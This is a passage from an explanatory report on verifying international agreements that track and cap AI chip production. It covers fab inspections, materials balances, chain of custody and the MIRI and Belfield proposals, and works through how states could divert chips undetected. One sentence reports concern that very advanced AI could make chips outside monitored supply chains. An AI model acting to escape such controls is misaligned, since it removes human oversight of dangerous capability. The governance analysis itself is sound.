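*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists measures that would fill the gaps in both proposals, including tracking past and future shipments and inspecting new chips for the required hardware controls. With these, the inspectors in the earlier example could ask about the 20,000 missing chips, and Aguirre's agency would know whether a factory had left out the locks. The paper lists a maximum number of chips as a separate measure, so a treaty could count every chip without limiting production.

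The case for a production cap rests more on the risk of breakout, a rapid attempt to do what the treaty forbids before others can stop it. A state that obeys a compute cap may still own a large, fully declared stock of chips. With 100,000 H100s running at full speed, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^27 FLOP in about four months. Under the Miotti treaty, a state could withdraw on six months' notice and would still have every chip it had bought.

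## Studies of how to verify chip production, 2024 and 2025

A compute cap does not establish how many AI chips exist or who holds them. Four studies examine how a treaty body could find out. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, including inspections of chip factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI completed in November 2024, rates each measure for verifying chip production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper from the US research organisation RAND, includes chip tracking in a wider verification scheme. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from the same month, analyses several possible agreements and ways to verify them.

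Agreement among these four studies is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent ones. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and the RAND paper. Wasil and colleagues credit two of their ideas to Mauricio Baker, the RAND paper's lead author.

### What the MIRI ratings mean

Scher and Thiergart rate a measure "High" if they know of no major technical obstacle to it. They rate it "Medium" if it needs some new technology that fewer than 200 experts could probably design and implement in a year.

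| Measure | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of the main plants in the supply chain | High | under 1 year |
| Inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs | High | under 1 year |
| Shared export controls | High | under 2 years |
| Chain of custody between firms | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Tracking of raw materials and equipment | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Checks of chip designs and tests of sample chips | Medium | 1–4 years |

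Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings and call the assumptions behind them very optimistic. Because they assume strong political will, the time estimates mostly cover technical work. The estimate of "under 1 year" for fab inspections therefore leaves out the time governments would need to agree on who may enter whose plants. They also list tracking the chip supply chain among the tasks that need substantial work in advance, so a government that read only the ratings might start too late.

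### Inspecting a fab

Inspectors would check that a fab has the capacity it claims and is not making or shipping chips without authorisation. If the treaty required controls inside the chips, they would check for those too. Scher and Thiergart propose using cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits alongside the visits.

To test a claim about capacity, Wasil and colleagues suggest looking at the plant's floor area or the number of its lithography machines. The newest generation of chips requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so the equipment also shows what kinds of chip a fab could produce. Its maximum output is roughly:

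wafers per year = M × r × h / k

A fab can make at most M × r × h / k wafers a year, where M is the number of machines, r is the number of wafer passes each machine completes in an hour, h is the number of hours each machine runs in a year, and k is the number of passes each wafer needs. For example, a hypothetical fab has 10 machines that each complete 150 passes an hour and run for 8,000 hours a year. If each wafer needs 20 passes, the fab can make at most 600,000 wafers a year. If it declares 450,000, inspectors should ask why a quarter of its capacity is idle. The reason may be maintenance or weak demand, and the machines' logs would help to settle it. The maximum does not show how many of the wafers carry AI chips.

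An inventory audit compares the fab's records with the wafers and dies in the building. It has to include unfinished wafers, which a fab always holds in large numbers because an advanced wafer spends months in production. Cameras monitor the fab between audits. Inspectors could also stay at a fab permanently, as Wasil and colleagues suggest for data centres.

Staff interviews work because it is hard for a large group to keep a lie consistent. The RAND paper cites an interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's mask, the stencil for its pattern. Such a change needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A fab that secretly altered an approved design would have to keep all those people quiet. However, a state could limit the secret to a few vetted employees, and the RAND paper rates the reliability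 of interviews as unclear. It also predicts that interviews will become less useful as AI takes over more of the work.

Of the measures on the MIRI list, checking chip designs takes the longest. Experts from each country would study a chip's design for hidden weaknesses, then test a few randomly chosen chips to confirm that the fab had followed the design. Wasil and colleagues propose taking some samples partway through production. A treaty that only counted chips could skip much of this work. The checks matter most when a treaty relies on controls inside the chips, because one side may then have to trust a control that its rival manufactured.

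According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons tour a commercial plant, agree on a plan, examine the site and review the records. The length and depth of a visit depend on which of three risk categories the plant's chemicals fall into. A chip treaty could likewise inspect a fab that makes AI processors more closely than one that makes chips for cars.

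These methods all require the consent of the state under suspicion. Wasil and colleagues expect some governments to find inspections invasive. They list hiding manufacturing capacity as the method of evasion, which raises the question of whether treaty members know of every relevant fab. Scher and Thiergart raise the more distant concern that very advanced AI could find new ways to make chips outside the supply chain that inspectors monitor.

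### A materials balance

Nuclear inspectors compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves it or stays in stock. The same method, called a materials balance, would work at a fab. All the figures in this example are invented:

| One month at a fab | |
|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 |
| Wafers broken or discarded whole | 200 |
| Wafers finished | 9,800 |
| Dies on each wafer | 60 |
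| Dies printed | 588,000 |
| Share that work, according to the fab | 75% |
| Working dies | 441,000 |
| Dies shipped to packaging plants | 430,000 |
| Dies added to stock | 11,000 |
| Dies unaccounted for | 0 |

Inspectors can verify most of these numbers themselves. They can count wafers, and the chip's design fixes the number of dies on each wafer. But the yield comes from the fab's own tests, and it changes from month to month, usually improving as the fab gains experience with a design.

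Suppose inspectors can establish only that the yield was between 72% and 78%. The number of working dies could then be anywhere from 423,360 to 458,640. The uncertainty in either direction is:

588,000 × 0.03 = 17,640 dies

If the true yield was 78%, the fab could have diverted 17,640 working dies and its accounts would still have balanced exactly. Packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and running at the speed of an H100, those dies could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than 100 times the MIRI draft's training cap. They would need the HBM first, so a count of memory shipments might reveal the diversion.

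Small losses are far harder to rule out. To be sure that nobody had taken 5,000 dies, inspectors would have to know the yield to within 0.85 percentage points. To rule out the loss of 130 dies, enough to reach the MIRI draft's cap in 90 days, they would have to know it to within 0.02 points.

Monitoring for a whole year helps only if the errors are random. If each month's estimate were off by about 17,640 dies in an unpredictable direction, the errors would partly cancel and the yearly total would be uncertain by about 61,000 dies. But a cheating fab would choose a consistent error, and by understating its yield by three points every month it could divert about 212,000 dies in the year.

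Inspectors can reduce their dependence on the yield by counting the scrap:

dies printed = dies shipped + dies added to stock + scrapped dies

A fab that wants to hide working dies now has to record them as scrap. If its true yield is 75% and it reports 72%, its records will show 164,640 scrapped dies, 17,640 of which work. If the fab has already removed the working dies, inspectors who count the scrap will find too few. If the working dies are still there, they make up about one in nine of the scrapped dies, and inspectors who test 27 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the scrap contained only 130 working dies, inspectors would need to test about 3,400 for the same chance.

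A fab could still defeat this method by replacing the missing dies with defective ones from an earlier month, unless inspectors had sealed the old scrap or watched its destruction. Whether a die counts as working is also partly a commercial decision, because manufacturers often sell partly defective dies as slower products. A fab could therefore reject dies for faults that a secret buyer would accept.

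Testing scrap would also show inspectors the fab's yield, a measure of how well its manufacturing process works. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the Oxford report, says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting each side's most important secrets. It contrasts road traffic data, which a state might easily share, with state secrets and the recipe for Coca-Cola. Yield data are closer to the recipe, so a fab's owner might let inspectors count its wafers but refuse them access to its scrap.

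### Following chips after they leave the fab

A materials balance covers dies only until they leave the building. After that, the studies rely on a chain of custody. In the MIRI version, firms document every transfer and every period of storage for components along the supply chain. In the RAND version, a verifier tests such records by picking chips at random and confirming where they are and who owns them, from manufacture to destruction.

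In a hypothetical case, a fab packs 2,000 dies in a sealed box and records the seal number and the count. The packaging plant checks the seal, counts the dies and signs for them. It later reports 1,960 finished chips and 40 failures, and each finished chip gets its own ID in the register. The server maker and the data centre sign in turn, and when a chip wears out, somebody certifies its destruction. If two firms report different numbers, inspectors know which transfer to investigate. Nuclear inspectors use seals like these, each with a unique identifier, to detect tampering and undeclared movement of material.

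Matching signatures do not prove much if one government controls both firms, since it can tell them to sign the same false number. Random checks of actual chips therefore matter more between rival states than between companies that want to avoid blame.

The checks require each chip to have an identity that nobody can copy. Otherwise, an owner could sell a chip and put its serial number on a cheaper one. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined state. They suggest a better-protected version of the secret key that an H100 already contains, or a "physical unclonable function", which identifies a chip by tiny manufacturing differences. They rate chip identity as highly feasible within one to three years.

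Inspectors need a larger sample to detect a smaller loss. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate the RAND paper cites. If 5,000 chips vanished from a stock of that size, inspectors would need to check about 2,400 registered chips for a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If 1,000 vanished, they would need to check about 12,000.

Those numbers assume that every honest owner can show inspectors every chip. In practice some chips will be away for repair or listed at the wrong address. Suppose this is true of 0.2% of chips. Among 2,400 checks, inspectors would expect about five innocent failures and three caused by the diversion. Because eight failures would not be unusual even without a diversion, inspectors would have to investigate each one. The RAND paper says more generally that methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle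 to separate small violations from statistical noise.

Its version of the chain could exempt people who hold only a few chips. Existing chips are a bigger problem because they have no recorded history, though the RAND paper says inspectors might be able to verify the location and owner of many of them. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding controls to old chips or gradually phasing them out. Scher and Thiergart wanted governments to start early and track the resale of H100s throughout 2025.

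Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes checks on American chip exports that the United States could put in place in about a year. They would cover only chips subject to US rules.

### Shared export controls

In the MIRI study's version of export controls, treaty members would agree on a list of restricted countries. Exporting AI chips or their major components to those countries would in effect require a licence from an international authority. The list could name the countries that need a licence or, more strictly, the only countries that do not. Scher and Thiergart give this measure a High rating and a time of under two years.

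The main purpose is to simplify inspection, because a treaty needs fewer governments to take part if fewer countries hold large numbers of AI chips. Wasil and colleagues add that customs records can expose a violation when a region imports far more chips than its declared data centres could use. A country could avoid this check by making chips at home or using older ones.

Scher and Thiergart think the main weakness is the difficulty of protecting the arrangement against a member that later decides to break it. A member with its own fabs could resume exports at once, and no inspection can prevent that. They also warn that tighter American controls could reduce US influence over AI in the restricted countries and speed up China's own chip production, though they do not know by how much.

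The RAND paper notes that US chip controls restrict harmless uses along with military ones. If governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, they could replace some bans on whole countries with checks on individual buyers, which would allow more exports and might earn chip companies more. Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, would restrict exports to make verification easier. A treaty could restrict exports first and allow more once verification is in place, but an importing country would want to know when the restrictions would end.

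### Time, staff and the size of a violation

The studies cover technology in much more detail than staffing. Scher and Thiergart expect many measures to need thousands of people, and they assume that recruiting them would be easy. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people. If the treaty body had ten posts at each of 20 fabs, figures invented here for illustration, it would need about 1,000 people, more than four times the number Shavit estimated for sampling chips worldwide. Cameras could replace some of them, but packaging and memory plants would need additional people.

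The MIRI study rates a chain of custody as harder than inspecting fabs, while the RAND paper rates it as technically simpler than the other devices and tests in its group. The ratings may differ because the MIRI version also covers components and involves many more firms. The RAND paper predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews would be the quickest to set up, because they need no new hardware.

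The studies differ most clearly in how small a violation inspectors must be able to detect. The RAND paper deals with the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. It suggests that governments might find it practical to start with a higher threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier developers were already near that level in early 2025, but acknowledges that this would miss dangerous work on a smaller scale.

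Scher and Thiergart expect the threshold to fall. A state could split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each, and they think the state would accept a cost increase of, for example, 30%. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, so its electricity use might not reveal it. They also want verification to make forbidden training more than 100 times slower. For this run, that would mean limiting the hidden stock to fewer than 1,000 chips.

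Better training methods will further reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited in the MIRI study. At that rate, a model that took 5,000 chips to train would take about 560 two years later, and inspectors would need nine times as many random checks to notice that 560 chips were missing from a stock of the same size.

This is why Scher and Thiergart put tracking from production first. The RAND paper recommends several independent ways to catch the same violation, since a cheater will target the weakest part of the system. Missing chips, a whistleblower or an intelligence service might reveal a hidden cluster. Using several methods protects better against the failure of any one, although these three are less independent if the same officials control the fab's records and choose its staff.

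The MIRI ratings are optimistic, while the Oxford report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to make its conclusions more robust. A government should treat the MIRI times as the fastest plausible schedule and plan for a longer one.

The studies also differ on the role of production limits. Wasil and colleagues treat fab inspections as a way to establish how many chips exist, whatever rule a treaty sets. The RAND paper argues that no treaty could hold back a given level of AI ability forever, because chips and training methods keep improving. It proposes using verification mainly to understand new abilities and prepare defences before they spread. The paper says governments that needed more time could restrict the manufacture and purchase of AI hardware, but it calls this option costly.

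## The proposed Secure Chips Agreement

The verification studies focus more on how to check compliance with a treaty than on why a state would accept the checks. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes offering states access to advanced chips in return for accepting them. His paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is dated September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute funded the work.

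Belfield describes four institutions. Governments would regulate the companies that train the largest models. An International AI Agency (IAIA), modelled on the IAEA, would set common standards and monitor them. The Secure Chips Agreement would determine which countries may import the most advanced AI chips. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would take over the largest training runs. Belfield assumes that better models will keep requiring more computation, and he accepts that his case would be much weaker otherwise.

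### Access to chips in return for rules

Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless it met the IAIA's standards. This rule is modeled on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states outside the IAEA's safeguards. A state that fell short of those standards could regain access by coming back into compliance. Members would also track their own advanced chips and keep them out of "excessively risky" training runs. The agreement would not limit how many chips anyone makes.

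Belfield does not define an excessively risky run. The closest he comes is a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, above which developers would have to tell their government about a run and might later need its approval. He also does not say how many chips make a "large quantity". At full speed, 3,200 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a country allowed to import 5,000 could still train a model above the threshold, given enough time.

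Only a few governments would have to join at the start, because the leading suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment on the nuclear export lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield expects other states to join to keep their supply of chips. He also expects members to refuse chips to any "compute haven", a state whose weak rules attract risky training as a tax haven attracts money.

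The threat to withhold chips works only if a country cannot stockpile them. Belfield argues that it can't, because new generations make old chips uncompetitive within months or years. This is a good argument about companies that want to stay at the frontier, but it is weaker if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous AI capability from spreading. Better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed, so a country could already own enough when its supply stopped.

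Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that critics could call it unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent limits on their purchases. He judged existing smuggling under US export controls to be relatively small, but this is hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's later estimate that 140,000 chips were diverted to China in 2024.

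Renting computing power is another way around the agreement. Chinese companies can buy computing time from data centres abroad, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. *Chips for Peace*, a similar proposed bargain published by LawAI, a research institute, would let members restrict cloud computing as well as hardware. Its members would also promise to share the benefits of safe AI, especially with states that would otherwise miss out.

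### The four phases

Belfield would build the agreement out of existing US and allied export controls, adding duties in four phases:

| Phase | Who reports | What they report | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registry | Chip producers, sellers and resellers | Transfers of advanced AI chips | Not specified |
| 2. Chain of custody | Each company that holds the chips | Receipt and transfer of chips | Auditors, at random |
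| 3. Hardware features | The chips, automatically | Replies to remote checks, such as location | Not specified |
| 4. Link to the IAIA | Companies and member states | Compliance with the agency's standards | The IAIA |

The registry would track chips from fab to data centre to destruction. A basic version could record transfers by company, and a later one would give each chip a unique identifier, either digital or physically added during production. Member governments would also share summary information about large data centres and large cloud-computing jobs on their territory.

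Governments would need this information because a chip's owner is often not its user. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, so a registry might list Oracle as the owner of chips that OpenAI uses to train its models. Belfield expected to build on US reporting rules in Executive Order 14110, but Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

In the second phase, the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it, and auditors could inspect companies in person, from fabs to data centres. Belfield does not say who would employ the auditors.

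Current US rules are much looser. Avellar explains that Nvidia and the companies that build servers are not liable for what resellers do with chips unless they know that a reseller plans to divert them. These companies must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. US rules also apply to foreign resellers, but tracing chips held by a foreign company may be impractical unless its government cooperates. An agreement between states could provide that cooperation.

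In the third phase, the members could require manufacturers to add security features, since members make all the latest AI chips. A chip might need a regularly renewed certificate to keep running, or work only in small clusters. Members could then sell chips with these limits to states that were not allowed to buy the normal ones. With multiparty control, the chips for a frontier training run would start only after every party had approved the run.

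Members could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. If a server in Europe queried a chip diverted to China, 8,000 kilometres away, light would need about 53,000 microseconds for the round trip, a delay that is easy to measure. Belfield greatly understates the difference in saying that the chip would answer a few microseconds later than one in Europe. Avellar rates the method as highly effective and not invasive, but notes that it reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored before installation.

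Hardware features come third because they take time to develop and build into new chips. Until enough chips had them, the agreement would rely on reports and audits.

In the fourth phase, states outside the IAIA could no longer accumulate large quantities of advanced chips. The agency would build up its own monitoring gradually, first checking whether AI companies had published the safety policies they promised, then testing remote monitoring, and finally running trial inspections of the largest data centres. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring.

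Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, because of the rivalry between the two powers, Chinese anger over export controls and American fears of espionage. He also argues that the agreement is fairer to China than the existing controls, since it offers a way to regain access to advanced chips. These positions are hard to reconcile, because China could regain access only by meeting the standards of an agency that he expects it not to join.

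### Would six companies be enough?

Belfield says that a first registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He argues that all six can track and report their transfers.

The list is a reasonable starting point because it contains the main designer of AI chips, the main manufacturer and four of the biggest buyers. Epoch AI still ranked those four buyers as the largest owners of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The companies' reports would also overlap, so a government could compare Nvidia's sales to Microsoft with Microsoft's purchases. Even partial reports would improve on what is publicly known, because companies don't disclose exact sales of most AI chips and Epoch AI has to estimate them.

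However, buyers outside the list have become much more important. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Of this, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses, whose spending almost tripled in a year, raising their share of the total from about 31% to 44%.

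The four buyers on the list would therefore account for at most 56% of Nvidia's data-centre sales by value. The figure is probably lower, because analysts usually count Oracle as a hyperscaler too. The list also omits CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI. Before the purchase, xAI owned most of the computing capacity it used. Anthropic has mostly rented its capacity, but it planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

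Nvidia's report would not fill these gaps, because its direct customer is often a server builder. Suppose Nvidia reports selling 100,000 chips to a server builder, and Microsoft reports receiving 60,000 of them in finished servers. The remaining 40,000 could be in the builder's warehouse, at a university or with a smuggler, and no company on the list could say which. Avellar describes a further layer of distributors, who sell mostly to many small resellers around the world.

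The registry would also miss some designers, such as AMD, which sells AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. TSMC would know how many dies it made for each company, but not where the finished chips went.

A fuller list could add AMD and Broadcom, the buyers Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, and the three companies that make HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). It could also add five large server builders and the three main distributors, bringing the total to a still manageable 22 companies, but it would leave out the resellers.

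The largest deliberate omission from the list is Chinese companies, including Huawei and Cambricon, which both sell AI chips. Reports from Nvidia and TSMC would not show how many AI chips Chinese fabs make. Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making such chips without foreign suppliers, and he accepted that restrictions would encourage it to try. The more China succeeds, the less of the world's supply the registry would cover and the less members would gain by withholding their own chips.

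Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to gauge how many chips might escape monitoring. They count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group. The other 3.36 million, about one in six, belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. If those 3.36 million chips were as fast as H100s, fewer than 0.4% of them could carry out a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days.

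The figures depend on how a registry defines an owner. Epoch AI attributes some data centres to a single technology company even though outside investors own part of them, and it attributes rented capacity to the cloud company. A legal registry would have to define ownership in advance, or two companies might report the same chips while other chips went unreported.

### Why company reports come before fab inspections

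Reports are easier to agree on than inspections, partly because few governments have to be involved. Five of the six companies are American, so the US government could require their reports on its own. The sixth, TSMC, is in Taiwan, so Taiwan's government would have to cooperate. Avellar notes that exporters already file shipment details electronically with the US government. Inspections would let outsiders into fabs, where chipmakers keep their most valuable trade secrets.

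Cold War history supports this caution. Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control agreements, and the first deals, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other intelligence. Belfield adds that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The IAEA agreed on its inspection model only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

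Even if no treaty follows, the United States and its allies could use the chip registry to enforce their export controls and decide later whether to tie it to AI safety rules. Inspectors will also need the registry eventually because, as Avellar points out, they cannot confirm that a site holds the right chips without a record of which chips belong there.

Self-reporting gives weaker assurance because a company can leave out some of its transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that records without regular, credible checks "risk becoming symbolic rather than operational." For instance, TSMC could understate its yield, and the other five companies would see only the dies it delivered. For agreements between rival states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends monitoring chips from the fabs onward.

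Avellar rates checks of export documents as low in effectiveness but not invasive, and on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive. Forged documents can defeat the checks, and determined smugglers may also defeat inspections. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that a group accused of smuggling chips to China had shown inspectors non-working copies of servers with serial-number stickers attached.

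Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If the registry misses sales through resellers, the hidden stock can keep growing, and governments have to keep searching.

Company reports would give China the least assurance. Five of the six companies answer to the US government, which could tell them to leave a secret data centre out of their reports, and Chinese officials would have no way to check. This would matter a great deal if China were asked to accept limits in return, though it matters little while the agreement serves only to keep chips from US adversaries. Belfield suggests that rivals could eventually inspect the US-led partnership for frontier AI, and that having so many governments take part would make a secret project harder to hide. He places such agreements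 with adversaries in the partnership's last phase, after the allies have built their data centres and trained their first models.

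## The MIRI draft agreement: tracking and capping new chips

The first members of the MIRI draft agreement would be the United States and China. Because neither would trust the other's reports, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre. Belfield's registry would instead start with reports from American and Taiwanese companies, and he expects China to stay outside. The MIRI draft would also let its members limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year. Belfield's agreement, the Miotti treaty and Aguirre's plan don't include this power.

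Article VI contains the production rules, and Article V governs the data centres where the chips end up. The Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses. They leave the inspection methods and the precise definition of a covered plant to unwritten annexes.

### Article VI, paragraph by paragraph

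| Paragraph | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor chip plants and key inputs, from fabrication to assembly |
| 2 | Stop AI chip production at any plant without working monitoring |
| 3 | Oversee the closure or conversion of monitored plants |
| 4 | Authorise and track transfers of AI chips and the equipment that makes them |
| 5 | Authorise and track transfers of other advanced chips and equipment to non-members |
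| 6 | Leave members free to trade other advanced chips and equipment with each other |
| 7 | Allow limits on total annual production of AI chips |

Under paragraph 1, monitoring starts with the fabrication of processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. It covers plants that make AI chips or could make them, so a fab that makes only phone processors on a five-nanometre line would probably have to admit inspectors too. It also covers key inputs, such as EUV lithography machines. Inspectors would need to track each new chip until it was installed in a declared cluster, and to make sure that nobody was building a secret supply chain.

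In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an early version of the draft, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make all the processor dies for AI chips. He called the estimate speculative, but argued that inspectors could go to those factories and track everything that leaves. Even if he is right, this would cover only the processor dies, and Article VI also requires monitoring at memory, packaging, test and server plants. Monitoring would also have to cover China's own supply chain, which already makes some notable AI chips.

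Paragraph 2 of Article VI would bar a plant from making AI chips until the technical body declared its monitoring acceptable. This gives owners a strong reason to admit inspectors quickly. Article V gives states 120 days to bring existing chips into declared sites, but paragraph 2 has no transition period. Read literally, it would halt AI chip production everywhere on the day the agreement took effect. Setting up fab monitoring could take up to a year, even on the optimistic estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Negotiators could avoid a long halt by having the monitoring installed before the agreement took effect. They would also need to settle who can reopen a plant, because the United States and China could each veto the declaration that a rival's fab needed.

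Under paragraph 3, the technical body would oversee a monitored plant's closure or switch to other products, and monitoring would end once the body was satisfied. A fab that switched from AI chips to phone processors would keep most of the machines it needed to switch back, so inspectors could argue that paragraph 1 still covered it as a plant that might make AI chips. The draft does not specify which paragraph takes priority.

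### Stricter rules for equipment than for chips

The rules in paragraphs 4 to 6 depend on what is being transferred and who receives it. The technical body would normally approve a transfer with a presumption of approval and refuse one with a presumption of denial.

| | Within or between members | To non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
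| Equipment for making AI chips | Consensus of the United States and China | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and equipment | No restriction | Authorisation and tracking |

Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment than about chips because an AI chip typically stays in use for only a few years, while a chip plant can keep making new ones for many years. They worry most about a country that joins the agreement, builds up its own chip industry with imported machines and then withdraws.

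Suppose AI chips last five years. A country that imports a million of them will have none left after five years unless it buys more. If it instead imports the machines for a plant that makes 200,000 chips a year, it will have a million chips after five years and can maintain that stock for as long as the plant runs.

The difference would probably be smaller under the agreement than it is today, though equipment would still be the bigger long-term risk. Owners often replace working chips because newer ones are faster and use less electricity for the same work. The MIRI draft would restrict research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them, so owners would have less reason to scrap old chips and an imported stock would stay useful for longer.

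The consensus rule could be hard for governments to accept. China could block the delivery of Dutch lithography machines to a new plant in Arizona, and the United States could block deliveries to a plant in Shanghai. The rule also covers transfers within a country, and the definition of equipment includes tools for etching, testing and packaging. Under a literal reading, an American fab would need China's consent to buy a replacement etching machine from an American supplier. An annex could exempt routine replacements, but inspectors would then have to check that the old machine had been scrapped and not moved to another plant.

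If Taiwan could not formally join, the presumption of denial would cut off the main manufacturer of AI processors from new equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Article VI would need a clause treating Taiwan as a member for transfers, and the draft has none.

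Like Belfield, Scher and colleagues see access to chips as a reason for countries to join. Their restrictions on non-members are much broader than Belfield's, because paragraph 5 covers ordinary chips made at 28 nanometres or below. A non-member might need the technical body's permission to import processors for phones. Non-members could still rent AI chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would check that the chips weren't being used for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals as a further step if necessary.

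### A new chip's route into a declared cluster

Article V requires each member to find its covered chip clusters (connected sets of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents) within 120 days, list them and bring them into declared sites. Inspectors must be able to reach these sites easily, for example within 12 hours of an airport with international flights. The technical body can tell a country to merge some sites if it has too many to monitor. If a small cluster had to move, its owners could keep the chips and use them remotely.

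Scher and colleagues argue against registering only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. Some governments might still prefer to register only new chips, since older ones soon become a small share of the total. Scher and colleagues also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some chips.

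In this example, which uses invented dates, a member submits its register of clusters on 1 March. On 10 March a batch of 2,000 new AI chips, which inspectors have followed since fabrication, passes its final test. On 12 March the government notifies the technical body that the chips will go to a data centre. Article V requires 14 days' notice, so the chips cannot leave the plant before 26 March. The technical body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. If the chips cross a border, both governments must also agree the route, custody and receipt with the technical body.

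The chips arrive on 2 April. The government has to update its register at least every 90 days, and the next update is due by 30 May. The chips could therefore run for up to 58 days without appearing in the register. Inspectors would need to keep their own list of approved transfers to cover the gap.

The register must list the location, type and quantity of the chips and how they are connected, which helps inspectors judge whether a site could carry out a large training run. It must also include serial numbers or other identifiers, but only "where available". If some chips had no identifier, an owner could swap 2,000 fast ones for slower ones without changing the quantity. For new chips, the annexes could prevent this by requiring an identifier at the final test.

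The 14 days need not delay deliveries much, because governments could file the notices during the months that wafers spend in production. Paperwork might be a bigger problem. Bare dies probably count as AI chips under the draft, so moving them from a fab to a packaging plant would also need approval. If the world made 2.5 million chips a year, shipped them in lots of 5,000 and moved each lot four times, the technical body would handle 2,000 requests a year, or about eight every working day. Smaller lots would mean many more requests.

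Articles V and VI conflict over small buyers. Article VI requires inspectors to track all new AI chips until somebody installs them in a declared cluster. Under Article V, sets below the 16-chip threshold can stay outside declared sites, and members need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. A university might therefore be allowed to buy eight new chips under Article V but not under Article VI. Under the more permissive reading, a violator could make nine purchases of up to 16 chips and collect the roughly 130 H100s needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Article V forbids combining chips in this way, but inspectors would have to notice that the nine buyers were working together.

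### The missile treaty behind the inspections

Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as their main precedent for inspecting production. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear delivery systems with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. For 13 years, each side could inspect designated plants where the other had made these systems. Inspectors posted permanently outside a plant could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile.

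Weighing vehicles would not reveal missing chips, because a small number would be enough to reach the draft's training limit. If a wafer holds 60 dies and 75% of them work, three wafers would supply enough chips to reach the limit in 90 days.

Under the MIRI draft, AI chips would lawfully leave plants every day, so inspectors would have to show that the number leaving matched the number made and that each chip reached its declared destination. To do this, they would need access to the wafer counts, yields and scrap inside the plant. INF Treaty inspectors never needed that kind of access, because a single banned missile leaving a plant would have been enough to prove cheating.

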